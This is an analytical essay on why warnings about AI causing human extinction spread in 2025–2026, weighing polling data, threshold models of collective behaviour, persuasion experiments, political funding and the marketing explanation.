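| government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |

On either measure, opposition to local data centers rose sharply while expectations of harm stayed about the same. The share strongly opposed rose from 31% to 44%. The last column has narrower intervals because it compares the same people's answers over time, which removes much of the random variation between two samples.

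The growing opposition to data centers doesn't seem to reflect a general turn against AI. It rose from 48% to 60% among heavy users of AI, who were much less pessimistic about AI's effects than non-users, and from 53% to 64% among non-users. Among Republicans it rose from 39% to 54%, at least as much as among Democrats. By September, according to Lichtenberg, 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos poll were worried about rising electricity rates, and the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania had both moved to pause or restrict data centers after first welcoming them.

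Someone furious about her electricity bill has a reason to share a post in which an insider accuses AI companies of gambling with people's lives, even if she rarely thinks about extinction. On this account, the warning spread more because people disliked the companies than because they feared extinction.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) offers some support. The share of all adults who think AI does more harm than good was about the same in 2026 (39%) as in 2023 (40%), when Hinton left Google, after a dip to 31% in 2025. But among adults under 30, it rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of under-30s with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41%, and the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62% to 75%. YouGov found that under-30s became much less concerned about AI ending humanity over roughly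 the same three years. If young people are especially likely to share posts, more of them could have been willing to share a warning even as fewer feared extinction.

The timing fits less well than it first seems. Several trackers found that opinion turned against data centers in February and March 2026. Annenberg's first interviews began about a week after Shumer's essay, when opposition was still just under half. So an alarming post about AI could get more than 70 million views before most of the change Annenberg recorded had happened. And many of the people who saw Coxon's post don't live in the United States, let alone near a planned data center.

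The Annenberg data also have gaps. The questions don't mention extinction, and Monmouth's polls show that fear of extinction can rise while general pessimism about AI doesn't. The interviews also ended on 19 July, two days before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Fear could have jumped in August without any of these polls recording it. Annenberg could learn more by interviewing the same people again and asking whether they saw or shared Coxon's post. If anger about data centers helped the post spread, people who turned against data centers between February and July should have been more likely to share it than people whose views didn't change.

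### Hidden agreement

Shared concern could still explain why the warnings spread, even if the level of concern held steady. People can keep the same belief quiet for years and then start voicing it all at once.

The economist Timur Kuran developed this idea to explain revolutions. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak. He calls this preference falsification. People see only each other's public behaviour, so the government looks secure even when most of the country would be glad to see it go. A minor event that makes the opposition look slightly larger can then lead a few people to speak out, which makes it safer for others to do the same, until support for the government collapses. In Persuasion, Kuran's examples include Lenin, who told an audience a few weeks before the February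 Revolution of 1917 that he would never live to see the great revolution.

If Americans had been privately afraid of AI since 2015 but embarrassed to say so, warnings could have spread without people becoming more afraid. People would only have needed to feel safer admitting their fear.

Mark Granovetter's threshold model shows how little it might take for a behavior to spread. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they will join. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99.

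The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. One person is now rioting, so the person with threshold 1 joins. That makes two rioters, so the person with threshold 2 joins, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the average threshold rises from 49.5 to 49.51, so the two crowds are practically the same. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one broken window. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing the original crowd as radicals and the new one as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

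Let *F*(*n*) be the number of people whose threshold is *n* or lower. If *n* people are rioting now, *F*(*n*) will be rioting at the next step, and the riot stops growing when *F*(*n*) = *n*. In the original crowd, *F*(0) = 1, *F*(1) = 2, *F*(2) = 3, and so on, so the riot grows until it includes all 100 people. In the altered crowd, *F*(1) = 1, so the riot stops at one person. The position of the gap matters as much as its size. If someone with threshold 51 had instead replaced the person with threshold 50, the riot would have stopped at 50 people.

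The model applies to warnings if we replace rioting with speaking up. Many researchers at an AI company might be privately afraid, but each will say so in public only after a certain number of colleagues have. One resignation could draw no response, and another a few months later could set off a wave of statements because the company had since hired one person willing to speak second. Sharma's and Coxon's departures could differ in this way even if Anthropic's staff were equally worried both times.

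Granovetter's example is fragile partly because everyone in it follows a threshold exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let people make occasional mistakes, so that someone might join slightly before their threshold was reached or hold back after it was. In their simulations, even a little randomness mostly removed the extreme sensitivity to one person, because someone else usually joined instead. It also let some groups start without a willing first mover. Both effects were stronger in larger groups. While one person's absence could plausibly silence a team of researchers, it's implausible that it would stop a post from spreading among millions of X users.

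Randomness also makes the outcome depend more on how much people want it. If that applies to X, the weaker response to Leike and Sharma is some evidence that their audiences were less interested in their warnings. Public attitudes would then help explain which warnings spread, although people may have been interested for reasons other than fear of extinction. Macy and Evtushenko's results come from simulations, and they note that Granovetter's original work had no empirical tests either.

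The model also creates a problem for anyone who uses it to defend the argument from shared concern. Granovetter's main lesson is that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". A warning that can fail to spread among people who agree with it can also spread among people who don't. He applies the same mathematics to rumours, where a person's threshold is the number of people she has to hear a story from before she believes it enough to repeat it. Only the people who started the rumour need to have believed it beforehand. The spread of Coxon's warning is therefore compatible with hidden agreement but isn't evidence for it.

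### Who was hiding what?

Hidden agreement is most plausible among people who had something to lose by speaking out, such as employees who might risk their careers or politicians who might risk ridicule. In posts quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic’s Jacob Coxon quits and calls Code Red* (2026), Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers soften their language to the press to sound sensible. According to SmarterX, Shumer wrote that he had been keeping "the honest version" of his views to himself because it sounded as though he had lost his mind. Kuran's theory would predict the sudden run of statements from researchers and members of Congress in September, but we would also expect those statements if Coxon had changed their minds.

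Even the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had publicly expressed concern by signing a statement in 2023 about the risk of extinction from AI. They may have hidden how likely they thought extinction was.

Ordinary people had less reason to hide their fears about AI, and close to half of Americans told YouGov they were worried. The most they risked by saying so was feeling silly in front of their friends. That can keep people quiet, but it is a much weaker pressure than fear of a secret police force.

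To find out whether people hid their concern about AI, we would need to know what they thought others believed. Preference falsification misleads everyone about public opinion, so if it was happening, people would have thought concern about AI was much rarer than it was.

Researchers have collected this kind of data on other subjects. *Americans experience a false social reality*, based on a representative sample of 6,119 people, found that 80% to 90% of Americans underestimated how many others were concerned about climate change and supported major policies against it. *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2017) drew on six surveys in the United States and China. *Actual and Perceived Concern for Future Generations* (2026) found that people in two American samples similarly underestimated how many future generations their fellow citizens cared about. Psychologists call this kind of error pluralistic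 ignorance, and hidden agreement about AI would require the same error.

There is very little evidence on this for AI. EMARKETER's *Experts miscalculate consumers’ AI trust and use* reports Pew research in which 79% of specialists thought consumers used AI several times a day, when only 27% did. Those figures concern use of AI, not fear of it. The only figure on extinction comes from Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll. Its respondents thought the belief that extinction was likely within ten years was twice as common as it was, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

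That result may reflect how people guess more than what they think about AI. People who don't know how common a view is may guess somewhere in the middle, which would make them overestimate rare beliefs and underestimate common ones, including majority support for climate policies. Few Americans expected extinction within ten years, so guesses had more room to be too high than too low. Asking how many Americans are concerned about AI ending humanity would be a fairer test, because the true share is close to half.

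A pollster would have to ask people, before and after a major warning, whether they are concerned and what share of others they think are concerned. Suppose 45% are concerned beforehand but the average guess is 20%. If the guess then rises to 40% while actual concern stays at 45%, people have learned that others already agreed with them. If actual concern rises to 65%, the warning or the events around it changed people's minds. If neither number moves much but the warning still gets 150 million views, the people who shared it were probably responding to something other than a fear of extinction.

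## Did the warnings create the concern?

In experiments, reading a few headlines about AI wiping out humanity makes people think such a catastrophe slightly more plausible. Researchers have usually measured this effect on the same day. Warnings can therefore create concern, but the experiments don't show that warnings created most of the concern that pollsters have recorded.

### Five headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American. Hoes and Gilardi recruited them through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. One group read the headlines and opening lines of five stories about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another group read about present harms such as biased decisions, a third read about AI's benefits, and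 a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same for every group.

In February, the existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In June the rise was 0.25 points, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step. On a ten-point scale that Hoes and Gilardi also used in June, the rise was about half as large relative to the scale's length, and it could be due to chance.

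| What people rated after reading existential headlines | Experiment and scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February, 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February, 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
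| likelihood of present harms | May, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| impact of present harms | May, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of getting an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines did nothing. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If no headline had any effect, three or four of 69 tests would probably still pass the usual 5% threshold by luck.

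The May result (−0.42) is the only one in the table that supports the common criticism that doom arguments distract people from the harms AI already causes. It narrowly missed the threshold after adjustment, and the effect disappeared in June. In February, the existential headlines also made people rate AI as more capable of causing present harms. Participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

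These experiments measured beliefs about AI, not fear of it. The February question was how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" a harm, so someone who thinks AI is powerful could give a high answer without expecting the harm to happen. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this problem and asked about likelihood and impact separately in the later experiments.

A bigger difficulty is that many people in the control group had presumably already heard about the pause letter, Geoffrey Hinton or the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. The experiments therefore show the effect of five more headlines. The first warning a person hears might have a much larger effect, which an experiment run in 2024 could not easily measure.

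### Messengers and messages

*AI x-risk in the news* reports larger effects from tests by the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise public awareness of existential risks. Participants answered questions about human extinction before and after they read or watched a real news item about AI. Awareness rose by 52% after an item from The Economist, 48% after items from CNBC, CNN and Time, and about 30% after two from Fox News. Average concern, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose by 1.3 points after the CNBC and Time items and by 0.7 after the Fox News video.

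The method probably accounts for part of these larger effects. When a survey asks what might cause human extinction, shows an alarming item about AI and then asks again, almost every participant can tell what the researchers are interested in. A participant who names AI the second time may only be showing that she paid attention to the item.

That problem affects all the news items, so the differences between them are more informative. The report suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust. This is plausible, but the items also differed in content, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the outlet from the effect of the content. A better test would show everyone the same article and vary only the outlet named as its source.

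Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that extinction is a poor subject for mobilising the public because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and find nothing in extinction stories that connects to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend focusing on nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

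This doesn't contradict Hoes and Gilardi, since a message can change what people believe without leading them to act. That difference would also help explain why so few of the voters who think extinction is likely treat AI as a top issue. But if stories about jobs and relationships raise concern more than stories about extinction do, some of the unease in polls probably comes from the former.

### A talk at Harvard

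A longer, more personal warning might have more effect than a headline. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spent 13 minutes summarising the book's case to about 180 people at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

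Kestin and Soares compared the survey answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The number who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 83 (93%) to 85 (96%).

Only six people did not agree before the talk, so overall agreement could rise only slightly, which researchers call a ceiling effect. The small change therefore does not show that the talk did almost nothing. The share who strongly agreed had more room to rise, and it went from 73% to 85%, an increase of 11 people.

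Suppose a talk persuades one in three of the people who don't already agree. If 93% of the audience already agrees, agreement rises by about 2 points. It would rise by 10 points among American voters, 70% of whom agreed with the same sentence in 2023, and by 20 points among the Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024, about 40% of whom agreed. The rise among the students would be more than eight times the rise at the talk, even though the talk is equally persuasive to both groups.

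Yet there is no reason to expect that a third of the students would be persuaded. People who attend an evening talk about extinction are probably more open to the argument than people who stay at home. This self-selection makes the change in agreement look too small, because agreement that starts high has little room to rise, but it may also make the talk look more persuasive than it would be to other people.

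The audience also estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised them, and newcomers changed theirs the most.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
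| a little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| a moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| a great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

This pattern suggests that warnings have diminishing returns, which would also fit the small effect of headlines in 2024. It isn't conclusive, because Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, when people whose views had just changed might feel that they had known little beforehand. The fall among experts is also due to only two people.

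Before the talk, people who knew the arguments well gave estimates similar to those of people who didn't. If hearing the arguments had created the audience's concern, the well-informed would probably have given higher estimates. But this comparison could miss such an effect if most of the newcomers came because they were already worried.

Some of the rise may also be politeness. The survey was anonymous, but people had just spent an hour listening to a man who thinks the danger is enormous. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if some of them left unimpressed, the talk was less persuasive than the matched group's answers suggest.

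### Before and after September 2026

Jacob Coxon's warning reached tens of millions of screens in September 2026, which offered a test on a much larger audience. In June, about a quarter of voters had told The Argument that extinction from AI was likely. In mid-September, 63% of adults told Politico's pollster that the risk of AI destroying humanity was at least moderate. Comparing the two figures suggests that fear more than doubled in about three months.

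Later polls show that it makes no sense to subtract one poll's figure from another's. Quinnipiac's 73% came from the end of September. In October, an ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll found that 33% of Americans saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. If the four figures were a trend, fear would have risen from about a quarter of the public to 73% and then fallen by more than half within weeks.

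A single unchanged opinion could produce the whole series of poll results. Suppose a woman has put the chance of extinction at 10% since the spring. In June she could say extinction isn't likely, in mid-September call the risk moderate, two weeks later say she is somewhat concerned, and in October not call the risk high. Pollsters would count her as worried twice and unworried twice.

Quinnipiac University Poll asked the same question in March and September, whether AI would do more good or more harm in people's day-to-day lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, and in September, 53% did. According to Al-Ahed News' *Poll Finds Most Americans Concerned About AI’s Potential Threat to Humanity*, the September poll interviewed 1,202 adults from the 24th to the 27th. Coxon's post was more than two weeks old by then.

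The margins of error were 3.3 and 3.5 points, so the margin for the change was √(3.3² + 3.5²), or about 4.8 points. The true change was therefore probably between a fall of 7 points and a rise of 3. That rules out a large increase since March in the share of people who expect AI to make their daily lives worse.

The steady total is much weaker evidence about fear of extinction. Someone can expect AI to be useful in daily life and still fear that it will kill her. Fear and general pessimism have diverged before, as they did in Monmouth's polls between 2015 and 2023. A steady total can also conceal opposite movements, for instance if some people found AI more useful over the summer and others found it more frightening. Quinnipiac gave no earlier figure for its question about human survival, so there is nothing to compare its 73% with.

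Opinion about AI's effect on daily life had soured before September. The share of people who told Quinnipiac that they expected more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Gallup found a similar rise over about a year, though it only brought the figure back to its 2023 level.

Another apparent jump in concern seems to come from a difference in answer options. In the spring, 46% of Americans told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative, and 31% said positive. In the October poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. But about a quarter of YouGov's respondents had chosen neither side or weren't sure, while almost everyone took a side in October. Among those who took a side, 60% were negative in the spring and 58% in October. The questions still differ, so this is only a rough check, but it shows no sign of a surge. However, YouGov reported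 from its survey of 18–21 September that concerns about AI were "rising quickly".

The question about AI ending the human race is the best candidate for a same-wording test of fear itself. However, YouGov compared its September figures by ideology with those from 2023, and that gap is too long to isolate changes in a single month. Still, hearing a warning evidently isn't enough to create concern, because over the same three years of warnings, concern rose by 19 points among liberals and not at all among conservatives. The two groups may have heard different warnings, trusted different messengers, or disliked the AI companies for different reasons.

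The Annenberg Public Policy Center's interviews ended in July, too early to help with September.

### Thinking of AI without a prompt

Warnings may do more to put AI into people's minds than to frighten them. Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has asked about 300 Americans at a time, recruited through Prolific, to list three events that could cause human extinction within a century. It counts how many mention AI, robots or computers. Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives these results:

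| Date | Share naming AI |
| --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 7% |
| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| by late August 2026 | 34% |

The last rise is larger than its margin of error of about 7 points, and it came before Coxon resigned. The Observatory guesses that faster progress in AI and the summer's news about rogue AI systems caused it. The AI companies' staff letter also came out in those months, so the timing doesn't show how much of the rise came from the incidents and how much from the warnings about them.

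In *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*, Otto calls the method rough because some participants don't take the questions seriously and some contradict themselves. People who take online studies for money may also read more about AI than other people do. But these problems were probably present in every wave, and they would have had to grow a great deal to produce a nearly fivefold rise.

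Over much of the same period, the share who told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending humanity went from 46% to 45%. If the two samples are at all comparable, Americans became far more likely to think of AI when someone mentioned extinction, but the share who said it worried them when asked did not grow. One would expect this if the warnings mostly reached people who already found the idea troubling but had rarely had reason to think about it.

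### How much, and for how long?

None of these tests followed people for weeks or months after a warning. For a rough idea of how long persuasion lasts, the Existential Risk Observatory cites research on newspaper opinion pieces in general. In that research, 15% to 20% of readers changed their minds, and about half of those changes lasted.

Suppose a third of American adults read a warning like Coxon's and respond as those newspaper readers did, and everyone who changes their mind goes from unconcerned to concerned. That last assumption is generous, because many readers were already concerned. Concern would rise by 5 to 7 points at first and settle about 3 points above where it started. The lasting effect would still be smaller than the 5.4-point margin of error for comparing two of YouGov's recent waves, so a warning could permanently change the minds of several million people without a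 visible change in the polls.

Warnings can have an even larger effect without changing the level of concern if concern fades. For example, 45% of people might be concerned, with warnings persuading 4% of the others each month while about 5% of the concerned stop worrying. About 2.2% of the population would then move in each direction every month, and the total would stay at 45% for as long as the warnings continued. If they stopped, concern would drop to about 25% within a year. YouGov's figures would look the same if warnings did nothing and nobody ever changed their mind. Interviewing the same people repeatedly could distinguish the two cases, because many individual answers would change in the first.

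So warnings may sustain much of today's concern, although the monthly rates here are invented. But the fear that Monmouth recorded in 2015, among people who had heard nothing about recent developments in AI, can't have depended on a steady supply of warnings.

Warnings can create concern while concern also spreads the warnings. Worried people share a post, some of those who see it become worried, and they share the next one. The size of the effect depends on how strong this loop is. If each extra point of concern spreads warnings enough to create another 0.2 points, an initial rise of 1 point grows to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 points. If it creates another 0.9, the same rise grows to 10 points.

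Nobody has measured the strength of this feedback loop, but headlines have small effects on concern, and people who already know the arguments shift even less, so 0.2 is more plausible than 0.9. At 0.2, four fifths of any rise in concern would come directly from its initial cause.

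## What else could explain why doom arguments spread?

Public concern and public warnings each explain part of the spread of doom arguments, but not why an idea Samuel Butler wrote about in 1863 became front-page news in the 2020s. Writers have offered six other explanations, ranging from a long-standing Western appetite for stories of ruin to the possibility that people heard good reasons and believed them. Several could be true at once, but each leads to different predictions about when the arguments should have spread, to whom, and in which countries.

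### An appetite for ruin

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, thinks people in the West want stories of technological ruin and keep finding new ones. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, he dates this to the end of the First World War. Before then, he finds the fear only among intellectuals, some of whom worried in the 1860s that industrial civilisation would collapse when coal ran out. The public took no notice. After 1918, writers and politicians across the West began to warn that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. After 1945, they named particular technologies and expected the end within their own lifetimes. The atomic bomb came first, followed by overpopulation, pollution, global warming and AI.

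According to Landau-Taylor, each fear that catches on goes through much the same stages:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Their reasoning is usually sound, given their assumptions, and the public ignores it.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of how the disaster could happen within a decade or two. The argument gets looser, though the careful ones still call it a model or a scenario.
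3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the picture without the caveats. Many people believe it, and some give money, stop saving for retirement or decide not to have children.
4. After twenty or thirty years without a catastrophe, people lose interest. Nobody announces that the danger has passed.

AI fits the second stage well. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from 2025, had to add a note explaining that 2027 was only its single most likely year for AGI and that its median estimates ran from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor argues that the step from "possible in principle" to "soon" always rests on weak assumptions, and that experts' calculations mostly make a shared feeling look rigorous.

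The polls show less clear evidence of the final stage. In a 2025 YouGov poll, eighty years after Hiroshima, most Americans still put nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction. Landau-Taylor could reply that people give this answer even though they no longer worry much about the bomb. But if so, the same is probably true of many answers about AI, and it is unclear how much popular fear of AI there is to explain.

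Fears about some technologies never caught on. Landau-Taylor lists engineered pandemics, electromagnetic pulse weapons, self-replicating nanomachines and accidents in particle accelerators, among others. He suggests that these fit less neatly into the story of a civilisation destroyed by its own hubris, and that the most competent activists chose other causes. I don't find the first reason convincing, because scientists who build a plague in a laboratory, or machines that could consume the planet, are about as hubristic as anyone could be. The second is more plausible, but it weakens much of the theory. If activists decide which fear succeeds, the public's appetite explains only why some fear succeeds, not which one.

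A steady appetite also can't explain the timing. The 1920 play *R.U.R.* depicted a robot uprising, and most people treated the idea as fiction for the next hundred years. In Landau-Taylor's own account, ChatGPT and Eliezer Yudkowsky's arguments that superintelligence was coming soon turned it into a popular fear. Neither of these was a change in the culture.

The long list of failed extinction predictions is weaker evidence against the latest one than it seems, because nobody would be around to record a correct one. Predictions of lesser disasters are a fairer test, and many of those did fail. The mass starvation that Paul Ehrlich expected in the 1970s never came. But some dangers shrank because people acted on the warnings. Landau-Taylor credits industry with solving pollution, and adds that most wealthy countries made the improvements compulsory. Other predictions were half right. The British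 politician Stanley Baldwin warned in the 1930s that bombers would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Civilisation survived, but bombers destroyed much of Dresden.

### Who stays for the whole argument?

The forecaster Nuño Sempere argues that people seek out and circulate arguments for doom more than arguments against it. People who think AI will kill everyone have a strong reason to spend years writing about it, while those who find the idea silly usually don't bother. A newcomer who reads everything on the subject will therefore mostly read work by believers.

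*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the economist Philip Trammell on how a related effect can mislead honest people. Trammell imagines listeners hearing a long argument one step at a time. Those who find a step unconvincing leave, and the rest stay for the next.

Suppose the argument has six steps, each step persuades 80% of the people who hear it, and anyone who rejects a step stops listening. Of 1,000 people, 800 accept the first step, 640 accept the second, and so on until 262 accept the conclusion and nearly three quarters of the original audience have left unconvinced. Only 328 people heard the last step, so believers can truthfully say that 80% of those who heard the whole argument agree with it. They can also tell any sceptic that four out of five people who considered her objection rejected it.

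The believers in this example might still be right, but the 80% is poor evidence that they are, because it doesn't count the people who left before reaching the conclusion. In a comment that Noosphere89 reproduces, another writer, 1a3orn, adds that weak early steps can even protect the later ones from criticism. Fraudsters who claim to have a fortune in Nigeria put off everyone except the credulous, so they rarely have to answer difficult questions. An argument with a far-fetched opening would likewise meet few objections to its ending.

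If Trammell is right, people who didn't choose to engage with the arguments should find them much less persuasive than the people who write about them do. There is a little evidence of this. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, every argument for AI risk got an average rating between 2 and 3 for how compelling it was, and so did the control argument.

Raemon, who came to believe in the danger over about four years, replied to Noosphere89 that critics' answers had helped persuade him, because they seemed to him not to understand or address the main points. Judging the quality of objections is a better test than counting believers, but here it relies on Raemon's own judgment, which is a weakness. Noosphere89 accepts that bad objections are some evidence for a claim, but thinks the filter is so strong that anyone can learn only a limited amount from the state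 of the debate.

The academic literature shows some of the imbalance that Sempere describes. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers and found that they often made bold claims with little support and sidelined counterarguments from other disciplines. The selection of papers may partly explain the imbalance. The review included only papers that focused on existential risk, and people who think the danger is imaginary seldom write whole papers about it.

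*Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk* describes extensive media coverage of sceptics, such as the researchers Timnit Gebru and Melanie Mitchell, but little rigorous academic work on their arguments. Most people hear about AI from the news rather than from journals. Selection of arguments therefore better explains why specialists in AI risk agree with each other than why the public has heard of doom arguments. But some specialists, such as Katja Grace of AI Impacts, have also written about the counterarguments.

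Optimistic ideas go through filters too. Engineers who build AI for a living have good reason to like the view that the risk is small, or that careful people should build it first. Frightened colleagues resign, as Jan Leike and Jacob Coxon did, and each resignation leaves the remaining staff a little more optimistic on average. The opinions a newcomer hears at an AI company might therefore be biased in the opposite direction from those on a forum about AI risk, though nobody has measured which filter is stronger.

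### Money on both sides

Some critics think doom arguments spread because rich donors paid to promote them. They usually have in mind effective altruism, the movement behind much of the funding for work on AI risk. One critic told Scientific American that more and more people were having second thoughts about letting the movement "set the agenda for the AI industry". A lot of money is involved, but the industry has also spent heavily against the regulation that many campaigners want.

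| Donor or group | Purpose | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | AI safety research, policy and training | about $400 million in 2025, $1 billion expected in 2026 |
| Longview Philanthropy | AI safety | about $60 million in 2025, $350 million expected in 2026 |
| Public First Action | more government oversight of AI | $80 million raised |
| Leading the Future | a single national approach with lighter rules | $125 million raised |
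| Meta | AI-related spending on state elections | $65 million announced |

The first two rows come from the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which describes many of its figures as best guesses. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The bulletin's figures for all the funders it lists add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice.

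Most of this money doesn't pay for persuasion. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* records a typical large grant, which gave a research organisation $28.7 million over three years, mainly to expand its technical team. The grant also paid for a governance team, internships and fellowships. People who take such fellowships may later write papers, brief politicians and talk to journalists, so research money can spread an argument even if none of it is spent on advertising.

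The timing suggests that funding may have helped doom arguments spread, since the expected total for 2026 is more than three times the 2025 total and the arguments became far more prominent in between. But donors also follow the news, so growing alarm may have led them to give more. About $250 million of the expected increase comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing to AI safety in 2025.

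The election money went mostly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums in American elections. Leading the Future's donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, Anthropic supplied half of Public First Action's $80 million. (Public First Action is unrelated to Public First, the London pollster.) Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million. That figure includes Anthropic's money, so it doesn't measure how much the industry spent to resist regulation.

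The super PACs' advertisements can't have changed many people's minds about extinction, because they hardly mentioned AI. Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future planned to talk about subjects such as immigration and the economy. The other side's advertisements were also about other subjects. One, quoted in Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026), praised an Oregon congresswoman for "standing up to big pharma".

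The money was probably aimed at politicians more than at voters. Leading the Future's affiliate Think Big spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had backed AI regulation and was running for Congress. He lost, which may have discouraged other candidates from backing regulation. But the industry then pulled back. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes a change in the super PACs' tactics to a bipartisan backlash. According to Sledge's figures, cited in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026), the two main networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election.

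Campaigners for stricter rules had less to spend on elections than it seemed. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that Anthropic had forbidden the use of its first $20 million for political advertising in federal elections, which newspapers had assumed the money would fund. But Public First Action did pass at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them*, even though the group lists transparency as its top AI policy issue.

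Promotion also seems to work better on officials than on the public. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that the firm's case for worrying about catastrophic risks fell short, although people supported the proposed regulations whether they worried or not. The Center for AI Safety, a small organisation, published its sentence about extinction in May 2023, and Bareis and colleagues note that the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated its words to the European Parliament that September. Her speech was one of the most important in Europe. It may have helped that hundreds of scientists had signed the sentence without being paid.

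### Is it marketing?

A company that says its product could destroy the world is also saying the product is very powerful. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described chief executives' dire predictions as "part fundraising" and part "justifying their existence". Anthropic had raised $30 billion the month before. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) concedes that warnings from companies spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up AI invite charges of hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing".

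In a Politico poll of Americans in September 2026, about half thought that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing to make AI products seem more powerful or important (The Express Tribune). The remaining quarter or so presumably chose neither. The poll measured public perception of the warnings, so it can't show whether executives such as Dario Amodei believe them. It does help explain why the warnings carried some weight, since people who took them for advertising would have had little reason to be alarmed.

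The two answers are also compatible, since an executive can be sincerely afraid and notice that investors respond well to expressions of fear. The marketing explanation depends on whether he would have stayed quiet if they hadn't.

The warnings don't seem to be mainly marketing, because some came from people with nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares. The desire to attract investors also can't explain a change in 2026, because AI companies wanted investors just as much in 2023. And the warnings are an odd way to market a product. In Townhall's *AI Moral Panic Demands Leadership, Not Pandering* (2026), a conservative critic who considers the fear baseless suggests that Harvard Business School use Amodei and Sam Altman as a case study in how not to sell one.

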